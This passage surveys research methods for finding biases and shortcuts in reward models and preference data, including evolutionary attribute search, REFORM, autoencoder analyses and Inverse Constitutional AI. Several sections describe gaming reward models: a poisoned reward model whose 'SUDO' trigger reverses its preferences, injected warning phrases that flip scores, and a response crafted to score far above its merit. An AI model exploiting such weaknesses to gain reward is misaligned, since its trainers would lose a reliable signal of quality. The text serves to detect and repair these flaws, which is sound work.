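To find out what their search might miss, Wang and colleagues planted biases involving three attributes that simple text patterns can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly," section headings, and lists. They made two copies of an ordinary reward model's scores. Whenever a response had the attribute, they added a fixed bonus to one copy and subtracted it from the other, which served as the judge's scores. They then added random noise to both copies to imitate the effects of all other attributes.

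In a test with the affirmative openings, the proposal step could still produce a relevant attribute when the noise was large compared with the bonus. Detection depended more on how often the attribute appeared in the sampled answers. It worked best when many answers had the attribute and many didn't, and became less likely as the share with it approached none or all.

In the proposal step, the language model can only compare the answers it is given. Suppose it is given eight answers to a prompt, and each independently has a 1% chance of having a certain attribute. The chance that at least one of the eight has it is 1 − 0.99^8, or about 8%. In the other 92% of cases, the model has no example of the attribute to compare with the other answers. An attribute found in 99% of answers is just as hard to detect, because all eight will usually have it. If the attribute appears in 50% of answers, the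 eight will include answers with and without it more than 99% of the time.

Mutation can find attributes that the sampled answers lack. Four of the ten confirmed biases appeared in fewer than 2% of the sampled answers, and two of these, triple spaces and the reporting checklist, appeared in none of the answers checked. But mutation still needs a starting point, and without the one answer containing a typo, the search might never have reached triple spaces.

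Wang and colleagues conclude that they probably haven't missed any obvious and pervasive biases. The test gives this some support, but it covered only the proposal step, used three familiar attributes, and had ten trials per condition, which leaves wide margins of error. Finding no bias in 13 of the 20 topics is therefore weak evidence that those topics have none.

### How far to trust the list

The search depends heavily on a single judge. Wang and colleagues reply that any sufficiently capable and aligned judge should work, because the biases they found are clearly undesirable to people, as their published examples are meant to show. This is convincing for triple spaces and invented quotations, but less so for suggesting professional help to someone distressed by a conspiracy theory, which some people would welcome.

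The examples also can't reveal biases that the judge shares with the reward model. Wang and colleagues point out that the same method could compare any two models, even if neither is better, so it directly finds disagreements between them.

The manual check at the end partly addresses this by letting a person overrule the judge, but it also means that the 17 candidates did not come from a fully automated search. The check came before the final test, so the researchers could not use it to remove candidates that had failed on the unseen prompts. It can only shorten the list, so it cannot catch biases that the search missed.

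People also chose the topics, some of them because they seemed likely to produce interesting responses. The search therefore still needs a list of topics, though not a list of attributes. Wang and colleagues tried to use real conversations from public collections but struggled to extract coherent, non-toxic groups that covered a wide range of topics. They acknowledge that synthetic prompts may differ from what users ask. Their results show that these biases exist on the chosen topics, but not how often they would affect real conversations.

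A bias in the reward model may also never reach the language model trained on its scores. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility because some of their attributes are far from anything a language model would normally write, but they argue it is hard to predict which biases will emerge during training.

The formula for the RLHF optimum gives a rough idea of the difference. Unsourced quotations appeared in 1.6% of the sampled answers to prompts about made-up events. If adding one always raised the reward by 1.2 and changed nothing else, that share would rise at the optimum to about 5% when β is 1 and to more than 99.9% when β is 0.1. Triple spaces earn a similar reward, but a model that practically never writes them gives training almost nothing to reinforce. The invented quotations are therefore a more serious finding than the triple spaces, though a less surprising one. The researchers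 did not tune a language model to test this, and they searched only one family of reward models, mainly because of the cost of the judge.

### REFORM finds failures without naming the cause

A different kind of search looks for individual responses that a reward model scores wrongly. One version is REFORM, from *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026). It also needs no list of attributes, but it outputs examples instead of descriptions.

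REFORM writes each response one token at a time. To produce a good response with a low score, it uses a language model tuned to give the kind of answer that the preference data favors. At each step, REFORM chooses among the model's five most likely next tokens based on how much each lowers the reward of the text so far, with an extra term to keep the text fluent. To produce a bad response with a high score, it uses a model trained on reversed preferences and chooses tokens that raise the reward. The reward model fails if it scores a good response below the original rejected response, or a bad response above the original preferred one.

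It can be hard to tell from an example why a reward model failed. In one published failure, the prompt asks how to launch a cyberattack on a bank. REFORM's response tells the user not to do it because it is illegal, but the text is full of random capitals and misspellings. The reward model gave this response −1.21 and gave the dataset's rejected response, which describes methods of attack, 2.08. The low score could be due to the capitals, the misspellings, or the refusal itself, since the dataset's preferred response also describes methods of attack and scored 3.28. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that their method finds failures but not the reasons for them, which would take a further analysis of attributes to find.

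The examples are still useful for repairing the reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang generated variants for the 5% of training pairs that the model already fitted best, labelled the failures with the correct preferences, and retrained the model from scratch with these pairs added. On one dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, this increased the training data from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. Robustness to padding, capitals, repetition and misspellings improved by 35% to 45% on average, although it fell slightly for capitals. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on this dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another.

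The retrained model can therefore be more robust without anyone learning what was wrong with the old one. A plain-language description such as "triple spaces between words" lets a developer test for the same preference in another reward model, or decide that it doesn't matter. The two methods could also be combined. REFORM steers generation towards responses that ordinary sampling would seldom produce, and a language model could compare the wrongly scored ones with correctly scored responses to propose attributes that Wang and colleagues' samples would not contain.

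## What's In My Human Feedback: reading shortcuts from the preference data

The evolutionary search and REFORM both need a finished reward model to test. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the preference data that reward models learn from. Its method finds how paired responses differ without being given a list of attributes, describes each difference in words, and estimates which differences predict people's choices. A developer can therefore spot a likely shortcut before training a model on the data, and trace it to the pairs the model would learn it from.

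The researchers applied the method to seven datasets. They include LMArena, a public website where users vote between two chatbots' answers; Community Alignment, with annotators from five countries; PRISM, which focuses on contested topics such as abortion and religion; and HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Another consists of Reddit comments, with upvotes instead of labels.

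### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues distinguish what a dataset could reveal about people's preferences from what it does reveal. A preference is measurable if the two responses being compared differ on the relevant feature often enough for the labels to show what people think of it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, no number of labels will show who would have preferred a religious one.

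An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which response people chose. On LMArena, the two responses differed in headings, lists and bold type in 45% of pairs, and the more heavily formatted one won more often. In another 10% of pairs, one response offered several options and the other gave a single polished version. This difference had no effect on the votes, although LMArena could have measured a preference for either style.

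Finding measurable preferences requires no labels, so developers can check a set of responses before paying anyone to compare them. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment were both told to start conversations about values, but the method found different kinds of features in the two datasets. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with "diverse values", and those differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had found that four independently sampled responses included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking for diverse values raised this to 60%.

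### From pairs of responses to described features

Movva and colleagues convert each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning. They subtract one response's embedding from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences, whereas other researchers train one on a reward model's internal numbers. Their autoencoder has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.

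The sign of a feature's value shows which response has more of that feature. If a feature stands for emojis, a positive value means response A has more of them, a negative value means response B does, and zero means they don't differ. Autoencoders usually allow only positive values, but the ones with that restriction learned many features twice here, once for each direction.

Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and writes a short description of the difference between the two responses. It does this five times with different pairs. GPT-5-mini then tests each description on 300 other pairs by marking which response fits it better, or neither. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's actual values. Movva and colleagues keep the description with the highest fidelity and drop the feature if that correlation is not significant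 after a Bonferroni correction.

This test is lenient, since a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass with 300 pairs and 32 features. The average fidelity was 0.33, so a typical description accounts for only about 11% of the variation in its feature. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and recommend reading pairs with a range of feature values. Still, about 20 of the autoencoder's 32 features passed on average, compared with 5 for principal component analysis, a simpler, standard technique for finding the main directions of variation in data.

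The last step uses the labels for the first time. For each feature, a logistic regression estimates

P(A is chosen) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, z is the value of the feature, and ℓ is the difference in word count. Both z and ℓ are rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The length term keeps features from looking important merely because they go along with length.

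An increase of one standard deviation in z adds β to the log-odds of A being chosen, which multiplies the odds by e^β. (The paper mistakenly has e^β multiplying the log-odds.) On Community Alignment, for example, writing in prose instead of lists has an average β of −0.37. Since e^(−0.37) is about 0.69, if a response would otherwise have even odds, being one standard deviation higher on this feature lowers its odds to 0.69 to 1, or a 41% chance of being chosen.

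Movva and colleagues also report a change in win rate, which is easier to read. It is A's predicted win rate when A has more of the feature, minus A's predicted win rate when B has more, at equal length. The order of the responses is random, so the two win rates should be about equally far from 50%. A change of −31 points therefore means a win rate of roughly 34.5% when A has more of the feature and 65.5% when B has more, not a fall from 50% to 19%.

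### How much of people's choices the features explain

The researchers used all the features together to predict the labels and measured the AUC. This is the probability that a random pair in which A won gets a higher predicted chance of A winning than a random pair in which B won. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Averaged over five datasets, the AUC was 0.672 for the features and 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data.

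Results varied widely around the average. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. A list of features from HH-RLHF therefore leaves out most of what a reward model could learn from that dataset. A regression on the full embeddings reached only about 0.70 on average, so about two-thirds of the gap between the features and the reward model arises before the autoencoder reduces the embeddings to 32 features.

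Some of what is missing may be impossible to put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared trained models with written criteria on 42 tasks, such as predicting which code changes a project accepted or which stories a magazine picked. The researchers collected criteria with four automated methods, including an earlier autoencoder method by Movva and others, and estimated how much undiscovered criteria would add. Written criteria could account for at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, but only 61% to 85% in humor, creative writing and peer review.

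In Community Alignment, some annotators explained their choices in writing. The method never sees these explanations, so they provide another check on its features. For example, one annotator chose a bike tour plan because its list made the route easier to follow, and the strongest feature for that pair was an itemized list. An LLM judge found that at least one of the four active features matched the explanation in 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The judge was told to ignore direction, so a feature about avoiding a topic counted as a match even if the annotator had praised the topic. The result therefore supports the choice of features, but doesn't show whether each one makes a response more or less preferred.

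Three machine-learning researchers from outside the project also rated 47 features, and the median rating was "helpful" for 41 of them and "interpretable" for all 47. These features came from the ten strongest in each of five datasets, so the ratings provide little evidence about weaker ones.

### Refusals and sustainability

The table gives some of the expressed preferences that the method found.

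| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
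| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

Refusing changed the win rate on LMArena more than any other feature. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which this feature was strongest and found correct refusals of toxic requests. Users had almost always chosen the response that complied. Avoiding sexual content lowered the win rate by another 14 points, and this effect did not change when the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

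Some of the refusals were not clearly right. In one published example, the user requests a mock interview with a plane crash survivor who seems to have eaten the other passengers. The feature is also broader than its description. It is active in 16% of pairs, but an LLM judge found explicit refusals in only 8.8%, so in nearly half of the pairs where it is active, neither response explicitly refused.

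LMArena users presumably wanted the answers they voted for, so their dislike of refusals is a real preference, even if a developer may not want to train on it. The finding about sustainability comes closer to a shortcut. Responses in Community Alignment that emphasized sustainability lost 34 points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. The examples suggest that annotators disliked sustainability advice the user hadn't asked for. When one user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, the rejected response recommended renting or thrift shopping for the sake of the environment. Another user wanted help building a first website and was told about hosting companies that run on renewable energy.

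The request for "diverse values" probably produced many of these answers, since a model asked to write four responses with different values will bring up the environment whether or not the user cares about it. A reward model trained on the pairs could learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, even in answers to questions about it. In one pair about restaurants in Barcelona, the annotator praised the chosen response for mentioning local and sustainable ingredients, but such a reward model would lower the response's score for that mention.

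The size of the effect varied significantly with the annotators' country and politics, which suggests that the effect came partly from their views and not only from irrelevance.

HH-RLHF could mislead a reward model in a similar way. Its annotators preferred direct answers to expressions of uncertainty, which is reasonable when the assistant can answer correctly, but a reward model may learn to penalize all expressions of uncertainty. Movva and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that training on HH-RLHF makes models more overconfident.

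### The same feature can win in one dataset and lose in another

To compare datasets directly, the researchers had GPT-5-mini look for a dozen features in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena but less likely on HH-RLHF. LMArena users strongly preferred an informal tone, but PRISM annotators disliked it more than any of the other features. Reddit users favored responses that took a critical stance and emphasized harms, but Community Alignment annotators rejected them.

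Developers often train one model on a mixture of such datasets. Opposite preferences may then cancel out or affect the model in ways no one intended.

People disagree within datasets too. Movva and colleagues estimated how much each feature's effect varied between Community Alignment annotators, and the preference for lists over prose varied most. Although prose lost 48 points overall, an estimated 18% of annotators preferred it, so a reward for lists would misjudge their preferences. The researchers predicted an individual's choices slightly better when they gave that person a separate weight for this one feature, learned from up to 16 conversations, and kept the weights for features such as political content the same for everyone.

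### Flipping 1,000 labels

Every feature has a value for every pair, so a developer can find the examples most responsible for an unwanted preference. Movva and colleagues swapped the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, so that the refusal became the preferred response. They trained one reward model on the original data and another on the edited data, and compared them on RewardBench 2.

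*RewardBench 2* (2025) gives four responses to each prompt, only one of them correct, so random guessing scores 25%. On the safety questions, the reward model trained on the original votes scored 8.9%, far enough below chance to show that it systematically preferred unsafe responses. After the edit, safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the other parts of the test, such as mathematics and following instructions.

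LMArena data has apparently had a similar effect on LLM judges. *VERA* (2026) reports that after judges were trained further on data that included Arena votes, their accuracy on the same safety questions fell from 81% to 50% for an 8-billion-parameter model and to 57% for a 14-billion-parameter model. The training data also contained judgments from another source, so the votes may not be the only cause. The 46.2% reached after the repair is well above chance but far below the judges' accuracy before the extra training.

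The benchmark may overstate how well the repaired model judges when to refuse. *UNMASK* (2026) found that in the safety questions, a response that refuses apologetically is almost always the correct one, so a reward model that favors any apology or refusal would score well. The increase shows that the edited data removed much of the penalty for refusing, but not that the model can tell when a refusal is justified. Testing it on harmless requests that sound dangerous would help show whether it can.

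Because LMArena also ranks chatbots by these votes, the same edit changed the leaderboard. Sixteen of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick dropped five places. On LMArena's Elo scale, a model with a 112-point lead wins about 66% of comparisons. A preference that would distort a reward model can therefore also distort the ranking developers use to judge their models.

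### Inverse Constitutional AI asks a language model for the principles

An earlier method also searches preference data without a list of attributes, but relies on a language model to suggest them. In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by a written set of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the process and work out a constitution from the judgments:

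1. A language model reads one pair and its label at a time and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output."
2. An algorithm groups similar principles by their embeddings.
3. It picks one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each of the remaining principles to the data and says which response it favors, or that it is not relevant.
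5. The method discards principles that are relevant to less than 10% of pairs or don't help to predict the labels, and keeps those with the most correct votes after subtracting the incorrect ones.

The final test is whether a language model that follows the constitution makes the same choices as the original annotators.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues used the first four steps to look for biases. They generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, selected suspicious ones by hand, and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. When a principle favoring numbered lists applied, it agreed with the label 62% of the time on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) and 72% of the time on PRISM. A principle that put neutrality ahead of information agreed with 58% of the PRISM labels but only 41% of the Chatbot Arena labels, so this preference also reverses between datasets.

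Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking the ten strongest features or principles from each method on each dataset. With length held constant, 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. When they put both sets into the same regression, 34 features and 21 principles remained significant, so each method found something the other missed. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, more principles than features were significant (8 to 4).

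Inverse Constitutional AI tended to produce broad principles, such as answering the question "with specifics." It missed the preferences for unsafe answers and for formatting on LMArena, and the dislike of sustainability on Community Alignment. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues had detected a preference for numbered lists on LMArena when they tested 400 candidate principles, so keeping only ten may explain part of the difference.

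The order of the steps probably explains more. A language model shown a single pair and its winner will tend to give a reason that sounds sensible, and "this response is more specific" fits many pairs. In the autoencoder method, the language model only has to name a difference that already recurs across the dataset. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) asked a language model for reasons to choose either option in a pair and condensed the reasons into a few dimensions. These captured 14% to 17% of the variation between options for moral dilemmas, movies and wines, but only 6% for language model responses. This is some evidence of how much plausible reasons can leave out, though some of the remaining variation may be irrelevant to anyone's preferences.

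A constitution also doesn't specify how to weigh its principles when they conflict. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) kept the principles fixed and found that an LLM judge applying them agreed with a simple majority vote of the principles only 73% of the time. A regression avoids this problem because it gives each feature an explicit weight.

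Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) later built *Feedback Forensics*, a toolkit that measures individual traits instead of whole constitutions, and its results offer a separate check on the LMArena findings. In 10,000 conversations from the site, structured formatting was the most strongly encouraged trait, with a strength of 0.17, while refusing had a strength of −0.05. Strength is a trait's agreement with the votes beyond chance, multiplied by the share of pairs in which the trait is relevant. The refusal result is consistent with the 31-point loss, since Movva and colleagues' refusal feature was active in 16% of pairs, and −0.31 times 16% is also −0.05. The toolkit's results also confirmed the contrast with PRISM, where annotators preferred more polite and less casual language.

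### Correlations, prompts and factual questions

The regressions show which features correlate with a response being chosen, but not which features caused the choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. The student probably cared about class sizes rather than alphabetical order, but the choice alone is consistent with either. Movva and colleagues hold only length constant when estimating each effect, so part of the penalty for refusals may come from their being vague or plainly formatted.

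The correlation is still the right thing to measure for predicting shortcuts, since a reward model can learn a feature that played no part in people's choices. But it shows only what a reward model could learn. Finding out whether a particular model learned the feature would require testing that model, for instance with counterfactual pairs. The right repair also depends on why the correlation exists. If annotators disliked sustainability because it was off topic, a developer should add pairs in which it is relevant, but more pairs would not help if annotators disliked sustainability itself.

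The method has little way to tell these cases apart because it embeds only the responses, not the prompts. Movva and colleagues tried including the prompt and found that it improved predictions by less than 0.01 AUC on average, perhaps because a response usually reveals what the user asked. On HH-RLHF, however, letting the prompt and response interact raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. A small average gain can also hide the cases that matter most here. Whether a mention of sustainability is a fault depends entirely on the question, yet the feature has the same weight for every prompt. The researchers had to read the prompts to find out why responses that mentioned sustainability lost.

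*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) criticizes autoencoder methods in general for using such fixed weights and for learning features without regard to what people prefer. The regression removes features that don't matter, but it cannot recover a preference that the autoencoder never represented. One alternative is to train a network to predict the choices and then extract features from it. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) tests this approach on the preferences of LLM judges.

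The method probably misses some rare shortcuts. Movva and colleagues chose 32 features partly because using more did not improve predictions, but with 128 features the method found 72 distinct ones on Community Alignment instead of 24. As with ARGO's rubrics, average accuracy is a poor measure of rare habits, so a developer looking for the next "goblin" might prefer the longer, more repetitive list.

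The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, because correctness may dominate people's choices on them and embeddings are unlikely to represent it. This excludes a large class of shortcuts, such as the numbered lists in the earlier example of 100 factual questions. An autoencoder could still detect that the winning answers contained more lists, but without a measure of correctness, the regression could not show whether people chose those answers for their lists or because they were right.

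## Sparse autoencoders inside reward models and tuned models

Movva and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder on text embeddings, but researchers can also train one on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads a response. They can then change one feature inside the model and see whether the score changes.

### Measuring a feature's effect on the score

A reward model processes text in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, h, to the next for every token. An autoencoder attached to one layer approximates this list as a sum:

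h ≈ b + z₁·w₁ + z₂·w₂ + …

Here z₁ is the activation of the first feature, w₁ is that feature's direction (a fixed list of numbers), and b is a constant. A researcher can switch a feature off by subtracting its term from h, then run the remaining layers as usual and compare the new score with the old one. If the score falls, the feature had been raising it. A researcher can also turn a feature up by increasing its term.

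An autoencoder may have 16,000 to 32,000 features, so switching off each one separately over thousands of responses is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It uses the gradient g, which gives the change in the score for a small change in each number in h. Switching off a feature should change the score by about −z × (g·w). For example, if a feature has an activation of 3 and each unit adds 0.4 to the score, switching it off should lower the score by 1.2. The later layers are not linear, so the estimate can be wrong for large changes. Researchers therefore use it to choose a shortlist of features, then switch those off to measure their actual effects.

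### An early search in a preference model

In 2024, Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann used this method on a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF. They trained autoencoders with 32,000 features each on six of its layers. They selected the 2,000 pairs, out of about 155,000, with the largest score gap between the preferred and rejected responses. They used attribution patching to narrow the 32,000 features to 300, then switched those off one at a time.

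Some features that lowered the score responded to "I don't know," repeated text and parts of web addresses. Switching off the "I don't know" feature raised the score of one preferred response from 4.79 to 6.02. Some features that raised the score responded to "No problem!" after a thank-you, and others to admissions such as "You're right" and "I stand corrected."

Riggs and Brinkmann then tested these features by writing their own responses. When "I don't know" was the intended answer, it scored −7.19, lower than an irrelevant statement that Paris is the capital of France. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score, as did telling the user that they were right and the assistant was wrong. They also used the list of features to write a response that scored far better than it deserved.

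Switching off the relevant features usually closed only part of the score gap, so those features did not fully explain it. Some of the effects may also be accidents rather than learned shortcuts, as with the triple spaces. An assistant in the training data would rarely, if ever, thank itself and then reply "No problem!", so the model had little chance to learn how to score such text.

Riggs expected this version of the method to do poorly at finding spurious features across a large dataset without a hypothesis. It was better suited to explaining why one response outscored another. It can also reveal side effects of a counterfactual edit. For example, someone who shortens a response to test for length bias may also delete the final punctuation mark, which can itself affect the score.

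### Features that differ between responses

Much of the later work on reward models ranks features by how much more active they are in one set of responses than in another. This takes little compute, but it doesn't show that the score depends on those features.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, trained small reward models on about 102,000 pairs of responses about safety, and an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the activations. They gave each feature the score

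s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the feature's total activation over the preferred and the rejected responses. C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, and it keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores.

No one has to name an attribute up to this point. GPT-4o then rated the top features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept only those rated 5. They explain that this removes spurious patterns that distinguish preferred from rejected responses but are unrelated to safety. A search for shortcuts would keep those patterns.

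The researchers used the 32 remaining features to find the pairs that most strongly favored safe responses, and swapped the labels on some of them. Swapping these labels, 5% of the total, lowered the smaller model's accuracy on safety questions from 92.3% to 71.8%, while its accuracy on ordinary chat rose slightly. When a random 5% were swapped instead, safety accuracy was 92.8%. The features therefore identify the pairs from which a reward model learns about safety. The experiment doesn't show whether the model's scores depend on those features, because it never changes them inside the model.

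In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) switched off features linked to a bias they had named in advance, a preference for Markdown formatting such as headings, lists and bold type. They compared activations on 500 texts, each with and without Markdown, and chose the ten features with the largest and most consistent differences. Across six reward models, switching these off raised accuracy by 7.3 points when the wrong answer had the better formatting, and lowered it by 5.1 points when the correct answer did. Without an autoencoder, they subtracted the whole average difference in activations between the two versions, which left overall accuracy between 48% and 60%.

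Two models can share a feature but rely on it to different degrees. Sun and colleagues took the ten features found in one Skywork model and switched them off in a model called Tulu. Accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on pairs where formatting favored the wrong answer, and fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on pairs where it favored the correct one.

Their results also show that an automatic description can hide a shortcut. In all the published examples, one feature responded to the double asterisks that mark bold type. GPT-4o-mini described it as "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts," so anyone searching the descriptions for formatting would have missed it.

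The autoencoder also introduces errors. In the layers Sun and colleagues used, replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction changed the score by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average, even with no features switched off. Many of the biases in the evolutionary search were about that size. Some of the error probably cancels when you compare two similar responses. Subtracting only the feature's own term, as described above, avoids the problem.

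### Preference instability and the random-feature control

A reward model's preference is unstable if it reverses when the responses change but their meaning doesn't. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a study from ETH Zürich, looks for the features behind such reversals in four reward models, including the Skywork model that Wang and colleagues searched for biases.

The researchers used three kinds of change. For paraphrases, they found the five tokens in each response that most influenced the score and had GPT-4o reword the text at those points. They repeated this up to 15 times, stopping once the worse response scored at least as high as the better one. For injections, they added a warning to the better response, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading," and an endorsement to the worse one. For backdoors, they used a reward model that other researchers had trained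 on poisoned data so that the word "SUDO" in the prompt reverses its preferences.

On HH-RLHF, paraphrases reversed 41% of the Skywork model's correct choices and injections reversed 36%. The trigger word reversed 92.5% of the poisoned model's correct choices. The injection figure is disputable because a warning that a response may be harmful arguably does change the response's meaning.

The researchers then selected what they call anomalous features, separately for each kind of change:

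1. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the activations of a middle layer.
2. For each feature, they subtracted its average activation on the original responses from its average on the changed ones, counting both better and worse responses.
3. They took the 200 features with the largest increase.
4. When the model scored new responses, they multiplied the activations of these features by a small negative number (−0.001 in the main results), which in effect switches them off.

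This ranking also depends on the features' activation rather than their effect on the reward. Switching off any 200 features changes the score, which might by itself restore some correct choices, so the researchers repeated the procedure with 200 random features as a control. The table gives the results for the poisoned model on HH-RLHF.

| Change | Reversed choices corrected: selected features | Reversed choices corrected: random features | Unchanged pairs still correct: selected | Unchanged pairs still correct: random |
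|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 95.1% | 14.1% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| Injection | 50.4% | 27.0% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Paraphrase | 35.4% | 34.8% | 84.8% | 86.7% |

The selected features clearly matter for backdoors and injections. A backdoor's trigger is the same word every time, so it activates the same features, and the injected phrases come from a short list. Paraphrasing replaces different words in every response, and the researchers conclude that its effect is spread over too many features for a fixed set of 200 to capture. They also suspect that some of those features carry legitimate meaning.

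The stopping rule may explain why random features correct about a third of the paraphrased pairs. Rewording stops as soon as the worse response overtakes the better one, so its lead is probably small and almost any disturbance could reverse the order again. Without the random-feature control, the selected features' 35.4% would have looked like a modest success.

Switching off 200 paraphrase features also lowered a smaller Skywork model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to 59.6%. The researchers also tried learning a weight for each feature and adding the weighted sum to the score. On the larger Skywork model, this corrected 81% of the injected pairs, compared with 25% for switching features off, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 hardly changed. On backdoors, it corrected only 21%.

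Some of the selected features may reflect which model wrote the paraphrases. On the larger Skywork model, a classifier using the autoencoder's features detected reversed pairs with 94.6% accuracy when GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, but only 72.5% when Claude did. The method also needs examples of each kind of change to find the features involved, and the researchers leave detection without examples to future work.

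### Preference tuning as changes to features

Researchers have also applied sparse autoencoders to feedback-tuned models, which produce text instead of a score. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a tuned model's sparse features to estimate the feedback implied by its activations, then compares these estimates with the true feedback. A later study made sparse features part of the training.

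In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) left two Gemma models unchanged and trained a small adapter for each on preference pairs, using SimPO, a relative of DPO. At one layer, the adapter reads the activations and turns sparse features up or down. It can act only through these features, so everything it learns is a change to them.

A language model sorted the features into groups by their descriptions. Style features concern formatting, punctuation and structure, and alignment features concern ideas such as honesty, safety and ethics. The table compares each group's share of the features active in the original model with its share of the features the adapter used, calculated from the published changes.

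| Model | Style: original | Style: adapter | Alignment: original | Alignment: adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.4% | 49.5% | 22.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.7% | 41.7% | 19.2% | 8.8% |

Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the adapters increase the use of style features and reduce the use of alignment features. Part of the fall in alignment's share follows from the rise in style's share, since the shares must add up to 100%. In the smaller model, alignment's share fell by 44%, not much more than the 37% fall for all non-style features combined. In the larger model, the falls were 54% and 34%, so that adapter reduced alignment's share more than that of other non-style features.

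A causal test gives stronger evidence about style. The researchers canceled the adapter's changes to one group of features at a time and measured the training loss, where lower means a better fit to the preferences. Training had reduced the smaller model's loss from 6.99 to 2.58. Canceling the changes to style features raised it to 5.12, undoing more than half of the improvement, while canceling the changes to alignment features raised it only to 2.63. In the larger model, the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style changes and to 2.67 without the alignment changes.

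This shows that an adapter can satisfy the preference data largely through style. Ordinary tuning may work differently, because the adapters badly damaged the models. The larger model's score on a set of math problems fell from 76% to zero, and its win rate in a test of open-ended answers fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. The same model with ordinary SimPO tuning solved 78% of the math problems. When Ferrao and colleagues trained a new adapter that could not use style features, the win rate recovered only to 5.6%, so style accounts for some of the damage but not most of it.

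The researchers also chose the two groups in advance. Without those groups, the pattern would have been hard to see in the larger model, where the ten most amplified features include ones for French instructions, medical statistics and account verification. The smaller model's top ten include a feature for dashes, which is easier to recognize as style.

### The solution-completeness confound

A feature can be linked to high reward for a different reason than its label suggests. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) found this when they looked for features of good reasoning in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They trained an autoencoder on a language model's activations as it processed 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions produced during reinforcement learning, then kept the features that best separated the two groups.

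On these features, the groups formed clear clusters, with a silhouette score of 0.79. This score measures how well groups separate, with 1 the best possible value and values near 0 meaning that they overlap. On all 16,384 features together, it was 0.005. The selected features therefore seemed to distinguish good reasoning from bad, but there is a simpler explanation:

1. High-reward solutions are more often complete. In this data, 99% of them put a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones, and 100% properly closed their reasoning section, compared with 83%.
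2. Any feature that responds to the end of a solution, such as a boxed answer, is therefore more active in the high-reward group.
3. Keeping the features that separate the groups best will favor features of this kind.
4. The researchers had labeled the groups "good reasoning" and "bad reasoning," so a feature that detects a finished answer looks like one that detects sound reasoning.

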